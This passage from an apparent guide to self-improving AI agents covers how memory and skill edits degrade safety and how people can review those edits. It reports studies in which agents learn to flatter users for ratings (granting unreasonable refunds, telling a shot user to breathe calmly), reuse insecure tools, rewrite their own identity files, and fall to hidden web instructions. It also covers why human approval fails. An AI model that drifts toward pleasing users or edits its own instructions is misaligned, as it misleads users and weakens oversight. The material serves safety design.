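When an agent saves a script as a tool, it also saves any security flaw in the script. Shao and colleagues measured this by giving agents pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an ordinary archive, and might write a tool to do it. It then had to unpack an archive that might contain a file whose path leads outside the chosen folder, a known trick for overwriting other files. A safe tool checks the path before writing anything.

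Across 25 pairs and eight models, the second task ended unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The paper's introduction gives a figure of over 76%, but that is close to the rate for the worst model, GPT-4o (76%). Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 56%, though it also judged the results and may have favoured itself. Depending on the model, the tool was flawed in 24% to 48% of cases. In the other unsafe cases, the tool was sound but the agent skipped a necessary check when using it.

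A tool can also be safe for one purpose and unsafe for another. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records. When the agent later used it on medical records, the tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

These rates do not show that reuse makes agents write worse code, since an agent that wrote a new script for every task might repeat the same mistake each time. But a flaw in a saved tool affects every later task that uses it, and after months of apparently successful use, neither the agent nor the user has much reason to look at the code again.

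Unsafe tool reuse is less common in newer models, if the tests are comparable. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports an average rate of 43% across ten later models, ranging from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Learning to please the user

A loop can easily collect a user's approval, but people sometimes approve of things that are bad for them or for others. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent that remembered its conversations and the ratings customers gave it, and tested it on the same ten requests after every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. After that, it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. A single conversation caused this change, so a loop can run for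 weeks without problems and still fail in the next cycle.

To compare models, the researchers wrote 40 cases by hand in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of past actions and ratings, followed by a new request. In one medical case, reassurance had earned good ratings, and the agent told a user who had been shot to stay calm and breathe deeply. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action that had earned good ratings over the one that served the user or the business. Without the histories, no model did so in any case. The researchers built the histories to make the wrong action look successful, so the result does not measure how often a real user's logs would produce such a history.

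Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of approval more directly in *MemEvoBench*. They gave nine models memories that mixed sound and misleading notes, then asked three rounds of related questions, saving each answer as a new memory. In some runs, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers. With this biased feedback, the individual results average 75% unsafe answers in the first round and 88% in the third, though the paper's text gives a first-round average of 71.6%. Without feedback, the average rose only from 76% to 80%.

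The high starting rates come partly from the misleading notes. On the advice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers in 27% of first-round cases without memory and 67% with it. The experiment measured unsafe advice, not flattery, and real users are rarely so consistently wrong. But it shows that praise can make an agent's behavior worse within three exchanges.

In a personal agent, the same process might begin when the user thanks the agent for its encouraging comments on a draft, and the nightly review records that she prefers encouraging feedback. Two months later, the agent reads a contract for her and mentions only its good points, and she thanks it again. Every signal in the log is positive, so a loop that relies on approval will count the change as an improvement.

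### Changes to standing instructions

OpenClaw's nightly job promotes memories only to MEMORY.md, but the agent can edit its identity file, SOUL.md, during ordinary work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a 48-hour experiment in which OpenClaw agents used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could change their own files. Some rewrote SOUL.md in response to posts they read. MiniMax-M2.1 rewrote it most actively, while weaker models tended to leave it alone. Agents whose original SOUL.md put security first made far fewer changes.

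The rewriting did not make the agents less safe on the one test the researchers ran. They gave four models the SOUL.md that a MiniMax agent had rewritten and exposed them to 30 web pages with hidden malicious instructions. Successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for Qwen3-32B, from 7 to 4 for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 11 to 10 for a larger Qwen model, and from 1 to 0 for MiniMax.

This is evidence against the idea that self-modification always weakens safety, but it concerns a single rewritten file. The result is probably explained by what the agents had read, since 34 of the 100 most popular Moltbook posts discussed safety. Agents that spent two days reading posts about acting without asking permission might have rewritten the file very differently. The test also covered only hidden instructions, and an agent can get better at resisting those while becoming more willing to please its owner.

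The agents stored what they learned in other places too, including new notes, log files, skills and Python code. A user who reads only MEMORY.md would miss most of these changes.

Text from web pages, emails and other outside sources can enter memory in the same way and keep influencing the agent long after the agent has read it. OpenClaw's nightly filter removes candidate memories from untrusted sources instead of lowering their score, so a planted note can't qualify by being recalled often. The filter also treats imported conversation archives as untrusted, because whoever supplied the file could have changed the labels showing who wrote what. The defence works only as long as the agent keeps those labels when it restates the text.

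### Reminders help only partly

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful. Shao and colleagues told their agents to treat memories as references and to decide each case independently. For the optimised workflow, they added an instruction to consider safety when choosing between answers.

| Test | Without the learned material | With it | With it and a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with saved strategies: successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
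| Coding agent with an optimised workflow: successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Hand-written histories: unsafe choices, average over models | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

In every row, the reminder recovered less than half of the loss. Results on later models are more mixed. With a reminder, GPT-5.2 stopped making unsafe choices in the sales cases but still made them in every customer service case. Two other models did worse in the sales cases after the reminder.

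Warnings helped agents more with other people's code than with tools they had made themselves. When the ten later models decided whether to use software with hidden malicious code, a warning reduced Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate from 95% to 3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 86% to 3%, though several models barely improved. For self-made tools, the average failure rate across all ten models fell only from 43% to 35%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's stayed at 40%.

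Letting the agent correct its memory was more effective in Xie and colleagues' experiments. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could use a tool to rewrite misleading notes and search the web, its rate of unsafe answers to the first round of advice questions fell from 67% to 19%. With biased praise, the rate rose to 30% by the third round, compared with 80% without the tools.

All these experiments used models released in 2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to an agent installed today. A newer model may reduce the problem, but GPT-5.2's failures in customer service show that a capable model can still follow a bad precedent.

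### Signs to watch and tasks to repeat

A user can notice some losses in daily use, and a short set of fixed tasks can catch others. The tasks below suit a personal agent that handles email, files and money. They supplement the thirty saved tasks and should use dummy tools, so that the agent doesn't make real payments, send real messages or delete real data.

| Loss | Signs in daily use | Fixed check tasks |
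|---|---|---|
| Earlier abilities | Routine jobs take more steps; the agent no longer loads a skill it used to rely on | A one-receipt expense report; a job the agent has not done for months; a report under a rule that recently changed |
| Safe behaviour | Fewer questions before the agent sends, pays or deletes; more refusals of ordinary requests | Five harmful requests it should refuse; a second payment after approval for only the first; an archive with a path outside its folder; a harmless request that sounds harmful |
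| Fidelity to the user | More praise and less disagreement; offers nobody asked for; unexplained changes to SOUL.md | A draft with planted errors; a false claim stated confidently by the user; a customer's unreasonable request for a refund |

The user should record how many steps each task takes as well as its result. An agent that still finishes the one-receipt report but now takes forty steps may have accumulated unnecessary checks, as the customer service workflow did.

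Lin and colleagues' design is a good model for running the tasks. The user makes a read-only copy of the agent's current files, then gives the same tasks to that copy and to the frozen copy from before the loop started. If the current agent fails a task that the frozen copy passes, the user can repeat the task with the learned files switched off, as in the test for faulty memory. If the agent still fails, the cause may be chance or missing information that the old files contained.

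Even a few tasks can reveal a large loss. If an agent's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, the chance that it would still refuse all five harmful requests in the table is 0.544⁵, or about 5%. The same five requests would be nearly useless for detecting a rise in harmful compliance from 17% to 23%. That would take hundreds of requests, so such testing is better left to the developer than to the user.

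The sudden change at round 60 is a reason to run at least the safety and fidelity tasks after every cycle that changes a file. Shao and colleagues recommend running a safety test suite before a change takes effect and marking the versions that pass, so there is always a known safe version to restore.

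## What a person needs to review

A saved safe version is useful only if somebody decides when to restore it. Human review gives that decision to a person, who reads an edit before or after it takes effect and can reject or undo it. If a loop makes 40 edits a week, and the user needs a minute and a half to read each one and check the part of the log it was based on, reviewing them all takes an hour a week, which is a lot to ask of someone who installed the agent to save time.

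### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Reading time per week | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every edit | 60 minutes | Any mistake the user recognises, before it does harm | Mistakes that look right, and more of them as the user tires |
| Approve only risky edits | 9 minutes, if 6 of the 40 are risky | Recognisable mistakes about money, messages or permissions, before they do harm | Mistakes in edits that the sorting treated as harmless |
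| Inspect afterwards, with rollback | As long as the user likes | Mistakes that the user finds in the change log or in the agent's behaviour | Whatever the agent did before the user looked |
| No review | None | Only what automatic checks detect | Wrong ideas about what the user wants |

Requiring the user to approve every edit is safest for them in theory, but it also delays good edits. If they ignore the queue during a two-week holiday, the agent keeps making mistakes that the waiting edits would have fixed.

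Reviewing changes after they take effect avoids the delay of reviewing them first, but a rollback restores only files. Suppose the loop changes the expense skill on Monday, the skill starts sending reports to the accountant's old email address, and the user reads the change on Friday. She can restore the old skill in seconds, but she can't take back the reports already sent. Restoring the skill also leaves in place any notes that later cycles wrote based on what the agent did that week.

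Some software teams choose to skip human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Such a team has to rely on automatic checks. A personal agent's automatic checks seldom include any information about the user's wishes, so a false note about the accountant's preferred currency would pass.

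A person could review only the risky edits, a compromise that some products already use for commands. Nous Research documents a default mode in which a second model assesses commands, lets low-risk ones run, refuses dangerous ones and asks the user about the rest. In May, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) described screening by risk as the only approach claimed to offer both few interruptions and high security, and listed no product that used it. Anthropic has since made a similar check the default in its coding agent, Claude Code. These checks assess what an agent is about to do, but an edit to a memory file does nothing when the agent saves it, so its risk depends on what it could lead the agent to do later.

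### Sorting edits by consequence

| Kind of edit | Example of a bad one | What happens | When to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task notes | The wrong port for the test server | The next attempt fails visibly and wastes a few minutes | In a sample |
| Facts about the user | "The accountant wants totals in US dollars" | The work looks finished, and only the user can tell that it is wrong | In a sample, unless the fact affects money, messages or access |
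| Skills that act on the world | The expense skill sends the report without asking | The agent does something that nobody can undo | Before the edit takes effect |
| Standing instructions and permissions | A line in SOUL.md telling the agent to stay encouraging | Every session changes | Before the edit takes effect |
| The loop's own rules and tests | Removing a saved task that keeps failing | Later bad edits pass the gate | The user makes these changes herself |

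Sorting edits by file alone can miss risky ones. "She approves payments to the plumber" would be saved in a memory file as a fact about the user, but the agent could treat it as a permission. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) organises permissions around four everyday consequences: spending, sending, deleting and accessing private information. Edits can be sorted the same way. An edit is risky, wherever the agent saves it, if following it could lead the agent to do any of these things without asking, or to change the amount or the recipient.

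Ordinary code can do much of this sorting. It can flag every edit to a script or a protected file, and any text that contains an account number, an email address or words such as "pay", "send", "delete" or "without asking". It will flag some harmless edits and miss a few risky ones. A separate model can check the remaining edits for risks the code missed, but it should not be able to clear an edit the code has flagged. The model that wrote an edit is a poor choice for this job, because if it treated one approval as general permission and saved a note saying so, it will probably also classify that note as harmless.

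### Reading a sample of the rest

Suppose 6 of the week's 40 edits are risky. The user reads those 6 and a random 5 of the other 34, which takes about 17 minutes instead of an hour. If 3 of the 34 are bad, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

1 − C(31, 5) / C(34, 5) ≈ 39%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k edits from n. The fraction is the chance that all five come from the 31 good ones. Over four such weeks, the chance of finding at least one bad edit rises to 1 − 0.61⁴, or about 86%.

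Reading a sample is a good way to discover that the loop writes bad edits but a poor way to remove them. Each bad edit has a 5 in 34 chance of being sampled, so over four weeks the user reads about two of the twelve bad edits and the other ten stay in the files. If she also reads all the remaining edits in any week when she finds a bad one in the sample, she reads an average of 1.2 bad edits a week instead of 0.4, and her average reading time rises to about 33 minutes a week.

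Rarer bad edits take longer to find by sampling. If one of the 34 edits is bad, the chance of sampling a bad edit is 15% in a week and 47% over four weeks. The software should pick the sample at random, because a user who picks edits that look interesting will skip dull-looking ones, such as a false note about currency.

These figures also assume that the user recognises a bad edit when she reads it, which the evidence on human review puts in doubt.

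### What the products let a user see and undo

According to Nous Research, Hermes Agent keeps a ledger of changes to skills that records who made each change, what kind of change it was, and the affected files before and after. The ledger distinguishes changes made by background jobs from those made by the agent in conversation or by the user, so the user can tell which edits nobody asked for. One command undoes a single change without changing any other skill, and it can also restore a deleted skill.

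The ledger can't block changes, however. Nous Research calls it "telemetry, never a gate", and a change still goes through if the software fails to record it. Once the file exceeds 5 MB, the software compacts it and, if necessary, drops the oldest entries. The ledger covers only skills, but the user can list memory entries and edit or delete them by hand.

Hermes Agent automatically snapshots the whole skill library only before the optional pass that merges and rewrites skills, and it keeps the last two snapshots. If the pass runs weekly and a user notices after three weeks that a merge dropped the rule about Swiss tax forms, the snapshot from before that merge will be gone, though she may still be able to undo the change using the ledger. Restoring a snapshot saves the current state first, so she can reverse a mistaken rollback.

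Pinning a skill does not stop edits to it, although Nous Research's documentation recommends pinning to protect a skill "from ever being touched". A user who wants to freeze a skill can make its files read-only for the account that runs the agent.

To see edits before they take effect, the user has to turn on write approval, which Nous Research leaves off by default for both memory and skills. The two have separate settings, so a user can roughly limit review to risky edits by turning approval on for skills and leaving it off for new memory entries. A note such as the one about the plumber would still go into memory without review. With approval on for skills, even those the user asked the agent to write wait for her approval.

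With approval on, the user can list the waiting skill edits with a one-line description of each, read the full before-and-after comparison, and approve or reject them. Nous Research warns that chat apps cut the comparison short, so the user may need a computer to read all of it. A single command approves everything in the queue, but a user who reads only the descriptions before running it can miss important changes, because "updated the expense skill" could describe either a fixed typo or a changed recipient.

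Users can review changes after OpenClaw makes them, because it saves a copy of MEMORY.md and writes a nightly summary of changes that includes short extracts. But OpenClaw's documentation on dreaming doesn't give a command for restoring the saved file, so users may want to keep their own dated copies.

Developers who use Anthropic's dreaming can choose to review its changes by comparing the old and new memory stores before switching. They can also undo the changes by attaching the old store again.

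### Review built into the loop

Warp, which makes a terminal and tools for AI agents, includes a person in every improvement cycle (Segner, 2026, *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude*). One skill does the work, such as sorting problem reports about Warp's software. A second skill, the improver, runs on a schedule. It collects people's comments on the first skill's output, compares them with what the agent had suggested, and drafts the smallest edit that would address the comments.

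In one case, the agent sorted a report correctly but left off the label "ready to spec", which means contributors can start planning a solution. A maintainer commented on the report to point this out and explain why the label applied. On its next run, the improver proposed that the agent use the label whenever a report describes a real problem, even if nobody has decided what the solution should look like. It submitted this as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can read and discuss before merging it. The request listed the comments that had prompted the edit, and a person approved it.

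This design addresses two weaknesses of a nightly review. The lesson starts from a person's explanation of the mistake, so the model doesn't have to guess what went wrong. The reviewer also sees the evidence next to the edit, whereas a finished skill in Hermes Agent contains the rule but not the incident that prompted it. Warp still expects some feedback to be wrong, and advises developers to limit whose comments count and to have a person check either the feedback or the final edit.

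Segner's article is a customer story on Anthropic's website and gives no measurements of how much the skills improved. Warp also has hundreds of contributors and thousands of code reviews to learn from, while a personal agent has one user. But Warp's founder, Zach Lloyd, says even a little feedback is valuable if it is detailed and comes from someone who knows the subject. The user of a personal agent could write "the accountant wants the rate on the date of the receipt, because the tax office checks it" instead of "wrong rate".

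### Eight nights without a review

All these arrangements depend on the loop running and on the user noticing if it stops. *How to build continuously improving agents* describes two agents that a developer writing as srinatar runs in his spare time. A nightly job reads their sessions and error logs. At the end of May, it found more than a hundred "model not found" errors. A misspelt setting had switched the agents to a weaker model for three days, and they had kept answering as if nothing was wrong.

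The nightly job later failed in the same silent way. When the developer casually asked whether all was well, the agent checked itself and found five background jobs that had not worked for days. One was the nightly job, which had failed eight nights in a row and recorded each failure in a file that nobody read. To fix this, he required every run to end with a note placed where he would see it.

This is one person's story, but any user who hears from the loop only when it changes something can't tell whether it found nothing to change or stopped running. A nightly note solves this only if the user notices when it is missing, so a separate program should warn her if no note has arrived by morning.

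### The case against relying on review

People get used to approving requests and stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

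Anthropic was arguing for its automatic check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants admitted choosing "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away, and only 3 read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. Of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking in 80, and the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files in 31, with some overlap. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. A loop that treats a hundred approvals as evidence that the user likes its edits could therefore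 be wrong.

If the user in the sampling example recognised bad edits only as often as Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, her chance of finding one within four weeks would fall from 86% to about 22%. She would probably do better, because she reads 11 edits in one sitting and knows her own affairs, but no study has measured how well people review edits to an agent's memory.

Good writing makes errors harder to see. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers of academic papers used to treat clear prose as a sign of clear thinking, but that the two no longer go together now that anyone can generate competent prose. His paper reports no experiment, but *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) gives an example. Researchers asked a model to choose the most relevant papers on a topic and write a review of them. The result looked competent at first, and only someone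 who knew the field could see its faults. Likewise, a reviewer can't tell from the writing alone whether "the accountant wants US dollars" should say "euros".

If a model summarises a month of edits for the user instead, it could leave out the important ones. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test in which a language model looked for errors planted in documents. The model found 50% of them in single documents but 2.8% in large batches, where it also reported errors that did not exist. It caught absurd insertions more often than reversed meanings, which are closer to the mistakes a loop would make.

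Review is also slower than production. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. By April 2026, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
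| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

As demand for review grew, the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. In public projects, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests get no review, and that AI agents do most of the reviewing when there is any.

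AI-written changes may also take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. A study by He et al. found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging.

Lighter review did not visibly lower quality at the company. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss many defects and gradual damage to the code. Much of the lost review may have been catching little, or the AI reviewers may have made up for it. Either explanation would support having fewer people read every change, but the company had automatic reviewers for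 most of its changes, and a personal agent has nothing comparable for its notes.

### Where a person's attention is worth most

The user can judge some edits better than any automatic check because she knows what she wanted. She can reject the note about US dollars in seconds, whereas a second model would find nothing wrong with it. But a program can test a script that calculates exchange rates more reliably than she can by reading it. She should therefore review edits about her own wishes and limits, and leave calculations to tests.

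People also seem to pay more attention to questions about goals than to repeated requests to run commands. According to Anthropic, users who approve 97% of individual commands reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, although they may reject a plan because they changed their minds rather than because they caught a mistake. A weekly question such as "Should I send expense reports without asking you first?" may get a more considered answer than six separate requests to approve edits to the expense skill.

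A person can spend the same time on tests and limits instead of individual edits. If saving a past task with its accepted result takes ten minutes, saving thirty takes five hours, as long as five weeks of reading every edit. The software can then run those thirty tests on every later edit. Segner reports that Warp also advises building the check first where a program can check the work, then letting the agent use it to improve.

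A user can also replace many approvals with a single rule. In three of the nine tasks in *Options, Not Clicks*, participants wrote a rule in plain language, such as never sending a particular tax form to anyone, and the software enforced it while an agent worked. But a rule written in advance may not fit a later situation. A user who forbids sending the tax form will have to make an exception when her accountant needs it.

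Tests don't remove the need for judgment, either. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 software practitioners, respondents gave more weight to their own reasoning about an AI-written change than to tests or explanations. These are self-reports, and people may be less careful when they're busy. A test checks only what its author thought of, and it becomes wrong when the accountant changes the rules. The user therefore has to reread her tests and limits, perhaps every few months, and whenever the agent surprises her.

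### What may run unattended

The loop can safely read logs and draft any edits without supervision, provided the drafts stay where the agent doesn't load them. It can also save task notes and ordinary facts about the user, remove exact duplicates and archive unused skills, because the user can reverse those edits and a mistake usually does little harm. Changes to skills that only calculate or format can take effect after they pass the user's saved tasks.

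The user should review any edit that could lead the agent to spend, send, delete or reveal something, and any change to standing instructions or permissions, before it takes effect. The loop should have no way to edit its own tests, limits, logs or approval settings. Similarly, the automatic check in Anthropic's Claude Code never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave automatic mode or run the command herself. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the agent code unattended but checks each review it writes of other people's pull requests.

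The edits that take effect without approval need several safeguards:

- Software outside the loop's control saves the text before and after each edit, with the message or program output that prompted it, and can restore any single edit.
- The agent still asks before it pays, sends or deletes, whatever its notes contain.
- The fixed safety and fidelity tasks run after each cycle that changes a file, and a failure restores the last version that passed.
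- The user reads a random sample each week, and a separate program warns her when the loop's report is missing.

A self-update loop also needs a rule for when to stop applying its own edits. Claude Code goes back to asking for approval after its automatic check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The loop could go back to drafting edits for approval when the gate rejects several in a row or the weekly sample contains a bad one. It should do the same when the user hasn't opened the last two reports, because edits are then taking effect without any review.
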